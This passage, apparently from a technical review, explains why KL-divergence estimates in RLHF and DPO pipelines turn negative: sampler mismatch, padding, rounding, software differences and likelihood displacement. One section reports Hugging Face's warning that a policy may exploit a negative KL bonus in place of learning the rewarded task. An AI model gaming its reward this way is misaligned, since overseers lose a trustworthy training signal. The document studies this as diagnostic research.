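The forum version of the FAQ also lists padding as a cause. When software generates several responses as a batch, it fills the shorter ones with a padding token to match the longest. It always inserts these tokens, whatever probability the model gives them. If the code fails to mask them, each adds log [π(pad)/π_ref(pad)] to the sum. The probabilities that the two models give to padding are unlikely to be meaningful, so these values can be extreme. If the padding token has probability e^(−12) under the tuned policy and e^(−10)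 under the reference, 40 padding positions contribute −80 nats. The estimate for one response then also depends on the length of the longest response in its batch.

Masking the padding incorrectly causes a smaller error. The FAQ's recommended settings use the end token as the padding token, because most decoder models have no separate one. Code that then masks every padding token also removes the real end token, whose log-ratio belongs in the sum. If tuning has made the policy more likely to stop, this removes positive terms and biases the estimate downwards. The mask should start after the first end token.

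### What a negative estimate does to training

When k1 is negative, the KL penalty in PPO becomes a bonus. Hugging Face warns that exploiting this bonus may be much easier for a model than learning what the reward model measures.

A policy can receive the bonus without any change in the text it generates. Let the reference be (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) as before, and let the tuned policy be (0.52, 0.26, 0.22), again with top-2 sampling. A is still twice as likely as B, so the generated text has the same distribution as the untuned model's text under the same decoder, and gets the same reward. But every generated token has a log-ratio of log(0.78/0.90) = −0.143. Over a response of 53 such tokens, the estimate is −7.6 nats, while the true KL is +3.3 nats. At the default β of 0.05 in Hugging Face's PPO trainer, the negative estimate adds 0.38 to the reward.

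Whether training finds such a policy depends on how the code applies the penalty. Some code puts the average log-ratio directly into the loss and differentiates it. *MDPO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion language models, warns that k1 in this position may reward a model for "negative divergences", and uses k2 instead. With exact samples, the gradient of k1 is zero on average, so occasional negative values pay nothing in the long run. Wang and colleagues give the gradient for other samplers:

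E[∇ log π(y)] = −∇ KL(μ‖π), with y drawn from μ and μ held fixed.

A step that lowers k1 therefore increases KL(μ‖π), moving the policy away from its own sampler. Under truncation, the step raises the scores of discarded tokens and lowers those of kept tokens on average. This flattening makes the estimate negative, and the penalty term does nothing to counteract it.

PPO more commonly treats the log-ratio as part of the reward and does not differentiate it, which makes the incentive less direct. Rewarding a token for its low log-ratio raises its probability, which raises its log-ratio again. Subtracting a baseline (the expected reward) also cancels any bonus that all tokens share. The policy can still learn to steer towards contexts where the generated tokens have very negative log-ratios. Hugging Face's warning is reasonable, but the FAQ reports no measurements from a training run to support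 the claim that exploiting the bug is often easier than learning the task.

There is better evidence that truncated sampling can flatten a policy during training. Wang and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for ten steps, using the same reward rule with two samplers. The rule counted responses over the length limit as failures and penalised long ones. With top-k 20 and top-p 0.95, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, rose by 0.215 nats per token, and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 78.7% to 75.3%. With exact sampling, entropy rose by only 0.007 nats and accuracy reached 84.0%. These runs had no KL penalty, so they did not reward a negative KL estimate. But the runs with truncated sampling produced a flatter policy, for which truncation can turn the estimate negative. The direction of the change depends on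 the rule, since leaving over-length responses out of the loss made the policy sharper in the two-billion-parameter runs.

The forum thread *Unstable PPO training* describes a run with a very negative KL of unclear cause. A user was training Gemma 2B to answer questions, using a separate model's relevance judgments as the reward. Hugging Face's TRL library reported a KL of −5529.82 and warned that incorrect generation settings sometimes cause this. It also skipped a batch because the average ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities, which should be near one, was about 2 × 10^15. Training then failed with undefined values. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. The user also tried setting a minimum output length, which is one of the settings the FAQ warns about.

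Chance cannot produce a KL estimate of −5,530, and decoding settings alone don't convincingly explain it either. Even over 1,000 tokens, the log-ratio would have to average −5.5 per token. A ratio that extreme suggests that the policy update itself had gone out of control, and the negative estimate may have been a symptom of that.

Without a KL penalty, a negative estimate is only a misleading number in a log. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, omitting the penalty is now common in GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt. Mismatched samplers still occur. Wang and colleagues surveyed training frameworks, inference engines and published recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed their training sampler, seven trained with a mismatched sampler and no correction. An older public recipe in RL4LMs' *Quick Start* combines a KL penalty with top-k 50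 and a minimum length of 50 tokens. This may bias its KL estimate, depending on whether the code scores tokens with the filtered probabilities or the original ones.

### Sampling from the scored policy

The simplest fix is to sample at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, with no minimum length. Hugging Face's FAQ gives these settings for its library: `do_sample=True`, `top_k=0.0`, `top_p=1.0` and `min_length=-1`. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with delayed updates, uses temperature 1.0, top-p 1.0 and top-k −1. The value that turns off top-k differs between programs. All of these settings should be set explicitly, because Wang and colleagues found that mismatches can come from framework defaults and from configuration files that ship with a model. Hugging Face's PPO trainer samples at temperature 0.7 by default, so the code also needs to divide the logits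 by 0.7 when it computes log-probabilities.

Unfiltered sampling draws more improbable tokens, so the text can be worse than what users of the deployed model see. Anyone who already has responses from the deployed decoder also has to generate a second set. For measurement alone, this is usually practical because the second set needs no human ratings or reward scores. In training, unfiltered sampling doesn't necessarily reduce quality. In the nine-billion-parameter experiment, it led to higher accuracy than uncorrected truncation.

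### Measuring the drift of the deployed decoder

If the goal is to measure the text that users receive, the code can replace log π with log μ in the log-ratio. This gives an unbiased estimate of KL(μ‖π_ref), which is 0.129 in the top-2 example. If the generation software records log-probabilities after filtering, the estimate can be computed without running the tuned policy again.

This figure includes the decoder's own effect in the drift. Even without tuning, top-2 sampling from the reference has a KL of −log 0.90 = 0.105 from the unfiltered reference. Isolating the effect of tuning requires applying the same decoder to both models, which for temperature sampling means dividing both models' scores by T. The KL between the two policies is 0.109 at temperature 0.7, compared with 0.063 at temperature 1, because the lower temperature magnifies the differences between them.

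With truncation, the KL between the truncated policies is often infinite. In the example, both models keep A and B, and the KL is 0.023. If the tuned policy had kept a response that the reference discarded, the KL would be infinite. A long text has many positions where the kept sets can differ. Under greedy decoding, the KL is zero if both models give the same response and infinite if they do not.

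Recomputing μ can introduce errors even when the model is the same. Wang and colleagues found that about 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside the kept set when the training code recalculated it, because its numerical results differed slightly from the generation engine's. If these tokens occur independently, about 45% of 1,000-token responses contain at least one, and each such response has a log-probability of minus infinity under the recalculated μ. Wang and colleagues prevent this by adding the sampled token to the kept set.

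A more direct solution is to record the set S of tokens the decoder keeps during generation and reuse it for scoring. *Stale but Stable* gives the formula, which sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, and cites Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 as a system that does this. Also applying S to the reference gives KL(μ‖π_ref,S), which is finite and cannot be negative, but it leaves out the probability the reference places outside S. A value of zero means only that the two models assign the same relative probabilities to the tokens the tuned policy's decoder kept.

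### Reweighting the samples

Importance sampling keeps the existing responses and multiplies each log-ratio by the weight π(y|x)/μ(y|x). The weight cancels μ in the expected value, so the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of KL(π‖π_ref) if μ can generate every response that π can. Temperature sampling meets this condition, but truncated sampling does not. In the top-2 example, A and B both have a weight of 0.80, so the weighted estimate is still negative, at 0.80 · (−0.094) = −0.076. Weighting cannot account for C, because C is never sampled. Wang and colleagues found the same limit in training, where exact token-level weights left 98% of the effect of truncation in place.

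Where the method is valid, its estimates can still have high variance. The weight of a response is the product of its token weights, so it varies widely when the response is long. At temperature 0.7, the token weights in the example range from 0.91 to 1.28, with a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1.017. For a response of 300 such tokens, chosen independently, the mean square of the weight is 1.017^300, or about 150. A common rule of thumb divides the number of responses by this figure, which would give 1,000 responses an effective sample size of about seven. Sampling again at temperature 1 is likely to be more efficient.

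Weighting each token separately keeps the variance down but corrects less. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applies a token-level weight to k3 because an older version of the policy generated the responses. This corrects the distribution of the next token in a given context, but the contexts still come from the older version.

Computing the weights also requires the true sampling probabilities. Wang and colleagues point out that vLLM, a widely used generation engine, by default returns log-probabilities from before truncation. Weights computed from these all equal one, so the correction has no effect, even though the code raises no error.

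## When do rounding errors and software differences change the sign?

Even when responses are sampled at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary, a KL estimate can be negative because computers round log-probabilities, or because the program that generates the responses computes slightly different probabilities from the one that scores them. Rounding in the final subtraction rarely matters for k1 if the code uses 32-bit numbers. The difference between programs can change the estimate by about a nat over a 1,000-token response.

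### Rounding in the subtraction

Models usually run in one of two 16-bit number formats, FP16 or BF16, while careful code computes log-probabilities in the 32-bit format FP32. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two 16-bit formats. BF16 covers a wider range than FP16 but is less precise. The next number above 1 is about 1.008 in BF16, 1.001 in FP16 and 1.0000001 in FP32.

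Subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves their rounding errors. In Amos's FP32 example, the tuned model's score for the sampled token is 10^(−8), the reference's score is 0, and both log-normalisers (the logarithm of the sum of exponentiated scores) are 1. The log-probabilities are therefore 10^(−8) − 1 and −1, and the exact log-ratio is 10^(−8). But FP32 numbers just below 1 are about 6·10^(−8) apart, so the first log-probability rounds to −1 and the computed log-ratio is zero.

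Regrouping the same four numbers avoids this:

log-ratio = (z − z_ref) − (L − L_ref),

where z and z_ref are the two models' scores for the sampled token, and L and L_ref are their log-normalisers. The code takes the two small differences first and never forms the log-probabilities. In the example it returns 10^(−8), as it should.

A sum over the whole vocabulary has a further problem. For nearly equal distributions, the term for token i is approximately

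(π_i − π_ref,i) + (π_i − π_ref,i)²/(2π_i).

When the KL sum is expanded for two nearly equal distributions, the first-order terms have mixed signs and add up to zero over the vocabulary, so only the much smaller squared terms should remain. If the probabilities differ by about 0.01%, the KL is about 5·10^(−9). Rounding a single log-probability near −1 can introduce a larger error than that, so the computed sum may be positive or negative.

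Amos replaces each term with π_i · (e^x − 1 − x), where x = log(π_ref,i/π_i). This adds π_ref,i − π_i to each term, which makes every term nonnegative. The added amounts sum to zero, so the total doesn't change. When x is near zero, the code has to evaluate e^x − 1 − x as the series x²·(1/2 + x/6 + x²/24 + …), because subtracting x from e^x − 1 would cancel the leading digits again. Schulman's k3 has the same form. At a log-ratio of 10^(−8), the ordinary FP32 formula for k3 gives zero, while the series gives 5·10^(−17).

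These formulas can overflow when the distributions are far apart, because reconstructing the log-ratios for a whole vocabulary involves exponentials of score differences. With reference scores of −50 and 0 and tuned scores of 50 and 0, the code would need e^100, which is too large for FP32. No formula can restore a difference that earlier rounding has erased, so regrouping doesn't help if both log-normalisers have already rounded to the same value. Subtracting the scores can also lose information. With reference scores of 0 and 2^(−25) and tuned scores of 1 and 1, FP32 gives two differences of exactly 1, so the repaired KL is zero although the distributions differ.

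Amos examines only the arithmetic and does not measure training outcomes. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made copies of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, each with one layer quantised to 8 bits, and measured the KL between the original and each copy. The true values were between 0.00004 and 0.00026 nats per token. PyTorch's standard KL function returned a negative mean for 24 of the 28 layers in FP16, but ranked all the layers correctly in FP32. When k1 and k3 were computed from FP32 log-probabilities, rounding changed their averages by less than 0.001% at KL values between 0.001 and 0.014.

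Sampling noise also hides FP32 rounding error in k1. A rounding error that shifted every token's log-ratio by 6·10^(−8) in the same direction could reverse the sign only if the true KL were below 6·10^(−8) nats per token. Under the Gaussian model, reducing the standard error to that size would take about 33 million tokens.

Storing log-probabilities in BF16 is much riskier. BF16 numbers between −1 and −2 are 0.0078 apart, so −1.500 and −1.503 both round to −1.5 and their difference disappears. Code should convert the model's scores to FP32 before the log-softmax and stay in FP32 until the average is complete. Yang and colleagues object to the usual advice that PyTorch users replace a negative KL with zero, because many of the inaccurate values are positive and would remain.

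### Different probabilities from the same weights

A model run in BF16 still defines a probability distribution, so k1 works despite the rounding as long as generation and scoring use the same distribution. They often use different ones because a fast inference engine such as vLLM generates one token at a time and reuses stored intermediate results, while training code scores the whole response in one pass. The two add up the same numbers in different orders, and in floating-point arithmetic the order affects the result.

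The number of requests a server handles together can change the order of arithmetic operations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 1,000 greedy responses by Qwen3-235B to the same prompt about Richard Feynman. They should have been identical, but there were 80 different responses. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

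Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM with the training backend FSDP, using the same weights from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For some tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. Reinforcement learning that was meant to be on-policy, with the policy learning from its own responses, had therefore become off-policy without warning. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, a later talk by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports a maximum probability difference of about 0.4 for a model with half a billion parameters. The largest gaps grew with response length and with differences in how the two programs split work across processors.

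The average matters more for a KL estimate than such extremes. In *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured a KL of 0.0008 nats per token between unmodified vLLM and the training code for a seven-billion-parameter model in BF16. Thinking Machines Lab found about 0.001 in a training run with an eight-billion-parameter model. Yang and colleagues found 0.0011 between two ways of running Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct within a single framework. A KL of about 0.001 nats per token therefore seems normal for BF16.

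An average error of about 0.001 nats per token adds up to about one nat over 1,000 tokens. The error per token can also increase over the course of a response. *ScaleRLT* (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and compares log-probabilities recorded during generation with those from a second pass. In FP32, the share of tokens that differed by more than 0.00001 rose from about 1% in 96-token responses to about 18% in 4,096-token responses. In BF16, the largest difference for a single token rose from 0.45 to 1.6 nats.

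Further compression within the engine can make the gap far larger. Yu and colleagues stored vLLM's cache of intermediate results in 8 bits and estimated a mismatch of 0.52 nats per token. Keeping the first layer's cache in BF16 and the rest in 8 bits reduced the mismatch to 0.0037. The same kind of compression had little effect on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, so a figure measured on one model may not hold for another.

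### When the mismatch can reverse the sign

Scoring the two models with different programs is the worst arrangement. Suppose the engine generates 1,000-token responses from the untuned model, so the true drift is zero, and the engine's and trainer's log-probabilities differ by 0.0008 nats per token.

| Program scoring the tuned policy | Program scoring the reference | Expected estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
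| Trainer | Trainer | 0 |
| Engine | Engine | 0 |
| Engine | Trainer | +0.8 |
| Trainer | Engine | −0.8 |

The last row can occur when the reference runs on a separate inference server. Six responses are enough to bring the expected sum of log-ratios to −4.8, beyond the 1% limit for exact samples. The error in the third row is harder to notice, but the row is just as wrong because it shows drift in an untuned model.

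An error that affects only the reference model's scores cannot make the expected estimate negative as long as those scores still form a probability distribution, because Gibbs' inequality holds for any second distribution.

Scoring both models with the trainer removes most of the problem, but the text still comes from the engine's distribution μ. For nearly equal distributions, KL behaves like half a squared distance, so its square root obeys the triangle inequality. Write D for the true KL(π‖π_ref) and m for KL(μ‖π), both per response. If we ignore the slightly different contexts that the two programs reach, the mismatch identity gives

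E[k1] ≥ (√D − √m)² − m = D − 2√(D·m).

This bound is negative only if D is smaller than 4m. The table applies it to Yang and colleagues' measurements of the gap between token-by-token generation and a full scoring pass.

| Format | Gap per token (nats) | Gap over 1,000 tokens | Sign at risk if true KL is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8.1·10^(−11) | 8.1·10^(−8) | 3.2·10^(−7) |
| FP16 | 0.000018 | 0.018 | 0.07 |
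| BF16 | 0.0011 | 1.1 | 4.4 |

The last column is a worst case, in which the engine's errors exactly oppose the direction of tuning. There is no obvious reason for ordinary rounding to produce this pattern, and errors unrelated to the log-ratio cancel on average. With BF16, the estimate should stay positive when the true KL is 6 nats per 1,000-token response, but the software could account for an estimate of −0.1.

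Outdated weights lower the expected estimate and can make it negative. Some systems let the engine generate with an older version of the policy while training continues, and that version is usually closer to the reference. If training has moved in a straight line and the engine's version has covered a fraction f of the way, the same approximation gives an expected estimate of (2f − 1)·D. After ten equal steps, an engine eight versions behind has f = 0.2, and the expected estimate is −0.6·D. This is mainly a danger early in training, because later on eight versions are a small part of the total distance.

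### Repairs

Yao and colleagues changed vLLM to return the probabilities it actually sampled from and to compute its output layer in FP32, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. They then weighted each training update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, with a cap on large ratios. This improved training of the 32-billion-parameter model but made little difference to a smaller one whose gap was already small. The weighting corrects the training update but doesn't change the logged KL estimate unless the code applies it there too.

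Qi and colleagues switched both the generation and training programs from BF16 to FP16. They generated responses to competition mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then scored them again with the same weights in the training code. The mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16. In training, a standard GRPO run in BF16 collapsed after peaking at 73% accuracy in one framework and 84% in another, while FP16 runs reached nearly 100% on the same problems. Training in BF16 and generating in FP32 also prevented the collapse, but generation took almost three times as long. FP16 has a narrower range than BF16, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that very large models may overflow it.

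Other developers have removed the mismatch entirely by making both programs perform every operation in the same order. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports identical probabilities from vLLM and FSDP for Qwen3-8B. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training framework that achieves the same in the configurations it supports. The framework's engine scores each finished response again in one pass instead of reporting the values from generation. Thinking Machines Lab also reached a KL of exactly zero, but its matched version of vLLM took 42 seconds for a test that the standard version finished in 26.

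Someone who only wants to measure drift needs less than this. Scoring both models with the same program in FP32 addresses the largest error, and generating the evaluation responses in FP16 reduces the remaining error.

### Tokens, templates and dropout

Many pipelines convert a response to text and then back to tokens before scoring it, which can cause errors unrelated to rounding. The policy may have generated a word as two tokens where the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, uses one. The scorer then evaluates a token sequence that the policy did not generate, and the resulting error can have either sign. Storing the original token numbers and scoring those avoids this error.

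Chat models use a template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. If generation uses the template and scoring leaves it out, the tuned policy's scores are conditioned on a different prompt from the one used to generate the samples, and the estimate can be negative. If only the reference gets the wrong template, the expected estimate cannot be negative, but it counts the effect of the template as drift.

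When a model has more than one end token, the scoring code may append one that the model did not generate. For example, a chat model may stop with an end-of-turn token, while the scoring code appends the tokeniser's general end-of-text token. The appended token then distorts the sum in the same way as unmasked padding. Appending an end token to responses that hit the length limit is a similar mistake.

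Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training and should be inactive during scoring. If it stays on in the tuned policy, each random pattern produces a slightly different distribution π_d. The expected estimate becomes

KL(π‖π_ref) − E[KL(π‖π_d)],

where the second mean runs over the patterns. Dropout of this kind can therefore only lower the estimate. It is easy to overlook with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. A common setup obtains the reference by switching these matrices off, so any dropout inside them affects the tuned policy alone.

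### Control measurements

A basic control is to run the whole measurement with a second copy of the reference model in place of the tuned policy. Every log-ratio should be zero, as in the example in PyTorch's documentation that scores a model against itself. Any other result suggests that the two scoring passes used different number formats, templates, batch sizes or programs, or that dropout was active. The second copy should go through the tuned policy's usual code, or the control will miss faults there.

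This control does not test the sampling, because two identical models give a log-ratio of zero on any text, including text from a truncated sampler or with the wrong tokens. It also misses dropout in a new LoRA adapter, because the adapter usually has no effect on the output at first. Scoring the tuned policy twice on the same responses detects the dropout, because the two sets of scores will differ.

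The sampling can be tested by comparing the engine's log-probability for each token, recorded as it generates the response, with the scorer's log-probability for the same token under the same weights. The mean of the engine's value minus the scorer's over sampled tokens estimates KL(μ‖π) per token, provided the engine reports the probabilities it sampled from. *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) describes how the training framework verl logs this mean at every step as "rollout_corr/kl". In SWIFT, another training library, the setting `--log_rollout_offpolicy_metrics true` records such figures without changing the training, according to the documentation page *Training Inference Mismatch*.

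Multiplying the result by the mean response length gives m. If the reported KL is well above 4m, software differences are unlikely to have changed its sign. Plotting the differences by position helps find the cause. A wrong template tends to produce large differences at the start of the response, a wrong end token produces a large difference at the end, and rounding errors appear throughout.

The comparison takes little compute. Yu and colleagues generated two responses to each of 16 mathematics problems, rescored the same tokens with a standard engine, and checked six engine configurations in 24 minutes on one GPU. This was enough to distinguish a mismatch of 0.4 nats per token from one of 0.03. Detecting a gap of 0.0008 takes more text, because under the Gaussian model the standard error falls to a tenth of that gap only after about 250,000 tokens.

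## What does preference tuning do to the probability of a model's own responses?

DPO often lowers the log-probabilities of both responses in a training pair, including the preferred one. This drop is well documented, but it does not explain negative KL estimates. It does not imply that, with exact samples and correct scores, the tuned model would give its own text less probability than the reference does. The tuned model mostly generates other responses, which gained probability during tuning.

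### How a preferred response can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin, which is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. If the preferred response becomes 25% less likely and the rejected one 87.5% less likely, the margin grows by log 6, or 1.79, and the loss falls. The lost probability goes to other responses, which do not appear in the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect likelihood displacement and defined it as a fall in the mean log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss.

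Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive when a single training step does this. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of log π(y_w|x) and log π(y_l|x) with respect to the model's weights. To first order, a DPO step on one pair changes the two log-probabilities by

Δ log π(y_w|x) = c · (‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l),

Δ log π(y_l|x) = c · (g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

where c is positive. The preferred response loses probability when g_w·g_l is larger than ‖g_w‖². In that case, pushing the rejected response down lowers the preferred one by more than the direct push raises it. Similar responses are most at risk because a change in the weights affects both in much the same way. The margin still grows, by c · ‖g_w − g_l‖².

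### What the first studies found

Several groups described the effect in 2024 and gave different causes. According to Razin and colleagues, Pal and colleagues linked it to pairs with a low edit distance, meaning the two responses differ by only a few changes. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) pointed to supervised fine-tuning before DPO. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. With supervised fine-tuning first, the log-ratios of preferred and rejected summaries both declined while the margin between them grew, whereas without it the preferred summaries' log-ratios stayed above zero.

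Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that the outcome varied with the model and the data. When they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on the AlpacaFarm dataset, the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell. When they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses gained probability and the rejected ones lost it. They attribute the difference to the larger model and to UltraFeedback's more distinct pairs, which can include one response from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. In a small synthetic problem, preferred responses gained probability when there were few prompts and lost it when there were many.

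Razin and colleagues showed that displacement needs none of these conditions. They trained models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and used one-token answers. The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every setting. For Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", it fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while variants such as lowercase "yes" gained probability. For OLMo-1B, trained to prefer "No" over "Never", it fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability. The results were similar when they skipped supervised fine-tuning and when they used IPO, another loss that depends only on the margin.

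The Llama result also contradicts a claim by Jian and colleagues that the preferred response's probability never falls by more than the rejected one's. The probability of "Yes", the preferred response, fell by 0.96, while the probability of "No" could fall by at most 0.01. The claim does hold for log-probabilities, as the formula for the margin shows.

Training a model with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" can also make "Yes" more likely, even though nobody trained the model to say it. The model scores each token by the inner product of a vector for the token and a vector for the context. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". In this example, "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 0), where the first coordinate measures how affirmative a word is. The direction is then (1, 1), so the scores of "No", "Never" and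 "Yes" change in the proportions 0, −2 and +1. If their probabilities are 0.85, 0.02 and 0.13, the mean change is +0.09. For a small step, each log-probability changes by the token's score change minus this mean, so in the same units "No" goes down by 0.09 and "Yes" goes up by 0.91. "Yes" gains because "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving away from "Never" also moves the model towards "Yes".

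For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity) from the context vectors. If H_w is the sum of these vectors over the positions of the preferred response, and H_l is the sum for the rejected one, then

CHES = H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

This score has the same form as the gradient condition, and a high score predicts displacement. In a test of this prediction, models were trained on separate subsets of 512 pairs, with scores ranging from low to high. The preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores and gained probability in the low-scoring subsets. Edit distance did not predict the change.

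Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues generated pairs of responses to unsafe prompts from two chat models and marked refusals as preferred. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. DPO then reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses did.

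### Later work on causes and remedies

Research in 2025 and 2026 examined which responses gain probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that a single training step on one pair also raised the probability of close paraphrases of the preferred response, while unrelated responses barely changed. The paper suggests that this effect may cause displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability. If that probability moves to paraphrases, the loss is harmless.

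Jian and colleagues argue that preference tuning often shifts probability to the response the model was already most likely to give. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from a small Qwen model and trained it on five correct and five incorrect ones, but left out its most probable answer. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted answer also gained probability. In another run with the same model, the probability of the preferred responses rose slowly at first and then declined, while that of the rejected ones fell throughout.

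The effect also occurs in multimodal models. *LeanPO* (2025) describes it in models that answer questions about video, and argues that repetition between frames makes it worse. *ACPO* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that process images.

Several newer methods weaken the push that lowers the rejected response's probability. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each rejected token a weight between 0 and 1, and lowers the weight of tokens whose penalty seems to interfere with preferred behaviour. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) traces the problem to the shared margin, which ties the upward push on the preferred response to the downward push on the rejected one. It describes losses in which the push on each response depends only on that response, so the downward push can fade once the rejected response has become unlikely.

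Other methods change the regularisation or the way the model learns from a pair. Jian and colleagues combine DPO with supervised fine-tuning in a two-level optimisation. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty underlying DPO with other measures of divergence. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps the pairs of similar responses that Razin and colleagues would discard. Its method searches for small changes to the weights that raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, instead of following the gradient of a margin loss.

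These methods can improve the model, but they do not fix a KL estimate. The estimate is an average over responses the tuned model generates, and it gives no extra weight to the preferred responses in the dataset.

### One log-ratio, three averages

Suppose that a prompt has a preferred response, a rejected response and one other response.

| Response | π_ref | π | Log-ratio | π × log-ratio | π_ref × log-ratio |
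|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.288 | −0.086 | −0.115 |
| Rejected | 0.40 | 0.05 | −2.079 | −0.104 | −0.832 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.65 | 1.179 | 0.766 | 0.236 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.576 | −0.711 |

In this example of likelihood displacement, the preferred response has become less likely even though the margin has grown by 1.79 and the DPO loss, with β = 0.1, has fallen from 0.693 to 0.608.

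On the tuned model's own samples, the mean log-ratio is +0.576. This is the reverse KL, which k1 estimates, and it cannot be negative.

On the reference model's samples, the mean log-ratio is −0.711, which is minus the forward KL and is below zero whenever the two models differ. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2024 to argue that falling implicit rewards are a normal part of DPO. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio, so its mean over reference samples starts at zero and has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. If β is 0.1 and the mean implicit reward is −0.5, the forward KL is 5 nats. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that the forward KL of a DPO policy can be arbitrarily large, so the mean has no lower bound.

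On the preference dataset, the log-ratio is −0.288 for the preferred response and −2.079 for the rejected one. In general, the mean for preferred responses can have either sign. Let p_w be the distribution that the preferred responses come from. The mismatch identity for decoders applies here too, with p_w in place of the sampler's distribution:

mean log-ratio of preferred responses = KL(p_w‖π_ref) − KL(p_w‖π).

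The mean log-ratio of the tuned policy to the reference on preferred responses is negative exactly when the tuned policy is further than the reference from the distribution of those responses, p_w. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses brings the reference close to p_w, which leaves DPO little room to raise the mean. Without that step, the reference starts further from p_w and DPO has more room. This agrees with what Rafailov and colleagues saw in their Pythia runs.

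They also conclude that the preferred responses must lose probability after such fine-tuning, but this follows only if the first term is exactly zero. Tajwar and colleagues object that a fine-tuned model may not reproduce the distribution of its training data, and that many pipelines sample both responses from the reference model. In such a pipeline, the preferred and rejected responses together are a sample from π_ref. If the pairs are unfiltered and held out from training, the average of their two mean log-ratios is therefore minus the forward KL. The preferred responses can still gain probability on average if the rejected ones lose more.

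In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tuned a Mistral 7B model with DPO and measured log-ratios on text from UltraFeedback's validation set, averaging them separately for each token in the vocabulary. Most tokens became less likely, and the changes were more extreme at smaller values of β. An average log-ratio of −10 for a token corresponds to a reduction in its probability by a factor of about 22,000. These averages do not estimate the reverse KL, because the tuned model did not write the text.

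### Can a model make its own responses less likely?

Preference tuning can lower the probability of individual responses that the model still generates. In the example, 35% of the tuned model's generations are the preferred or the rejected response, both of which have negative log-ratios. But a response that loses probability also appears less often. Responses that tuning has made at most one eighth as likely as before can make up at most one eighth of all generations, and in the example they make up 5%.

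The average of a small sample can also be negative, with a 3.5% chance for ten generations in the example. If the generations are selected, their average can be negative at any sample size. In the example, keeping only the generations that match a response in the preference dataset always gives a negative average. A modified decoder also selects responses, because it makes some of them more common than they are under π.

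"The model's own responses" can also refer to responses from the model before tuning. Preference pairs often come from this earlier version, as in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. Those responses are samples from the reference model, so their mean log-ratio has to fall. Reusing them instead of generating new ones from the tuned model gives a negative KL estimate that more data cannot correct. The same can happen when a pipeline generates evaluation responses once and rescores them at every checkpoint.

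Displacement itself does the opposite of what the common explanation claims, at least in this example. A policy with probabilities of 0.686, 0.114 and 0.20 has the same margin and DPO loss as the displaced policy, but its preferred response has gained probability.

| | Preferred response gains | Preferred response loses |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned probabilities | 0.686, 0.114, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.050, 0.650 |
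| True KL | 0.226 | 0.576 |
| Chance that ten samples average below zero | 10.3% | 3.5% |

Displacement more than doubles the KL here, which raises the expected estimate and makes a negative one rarer.

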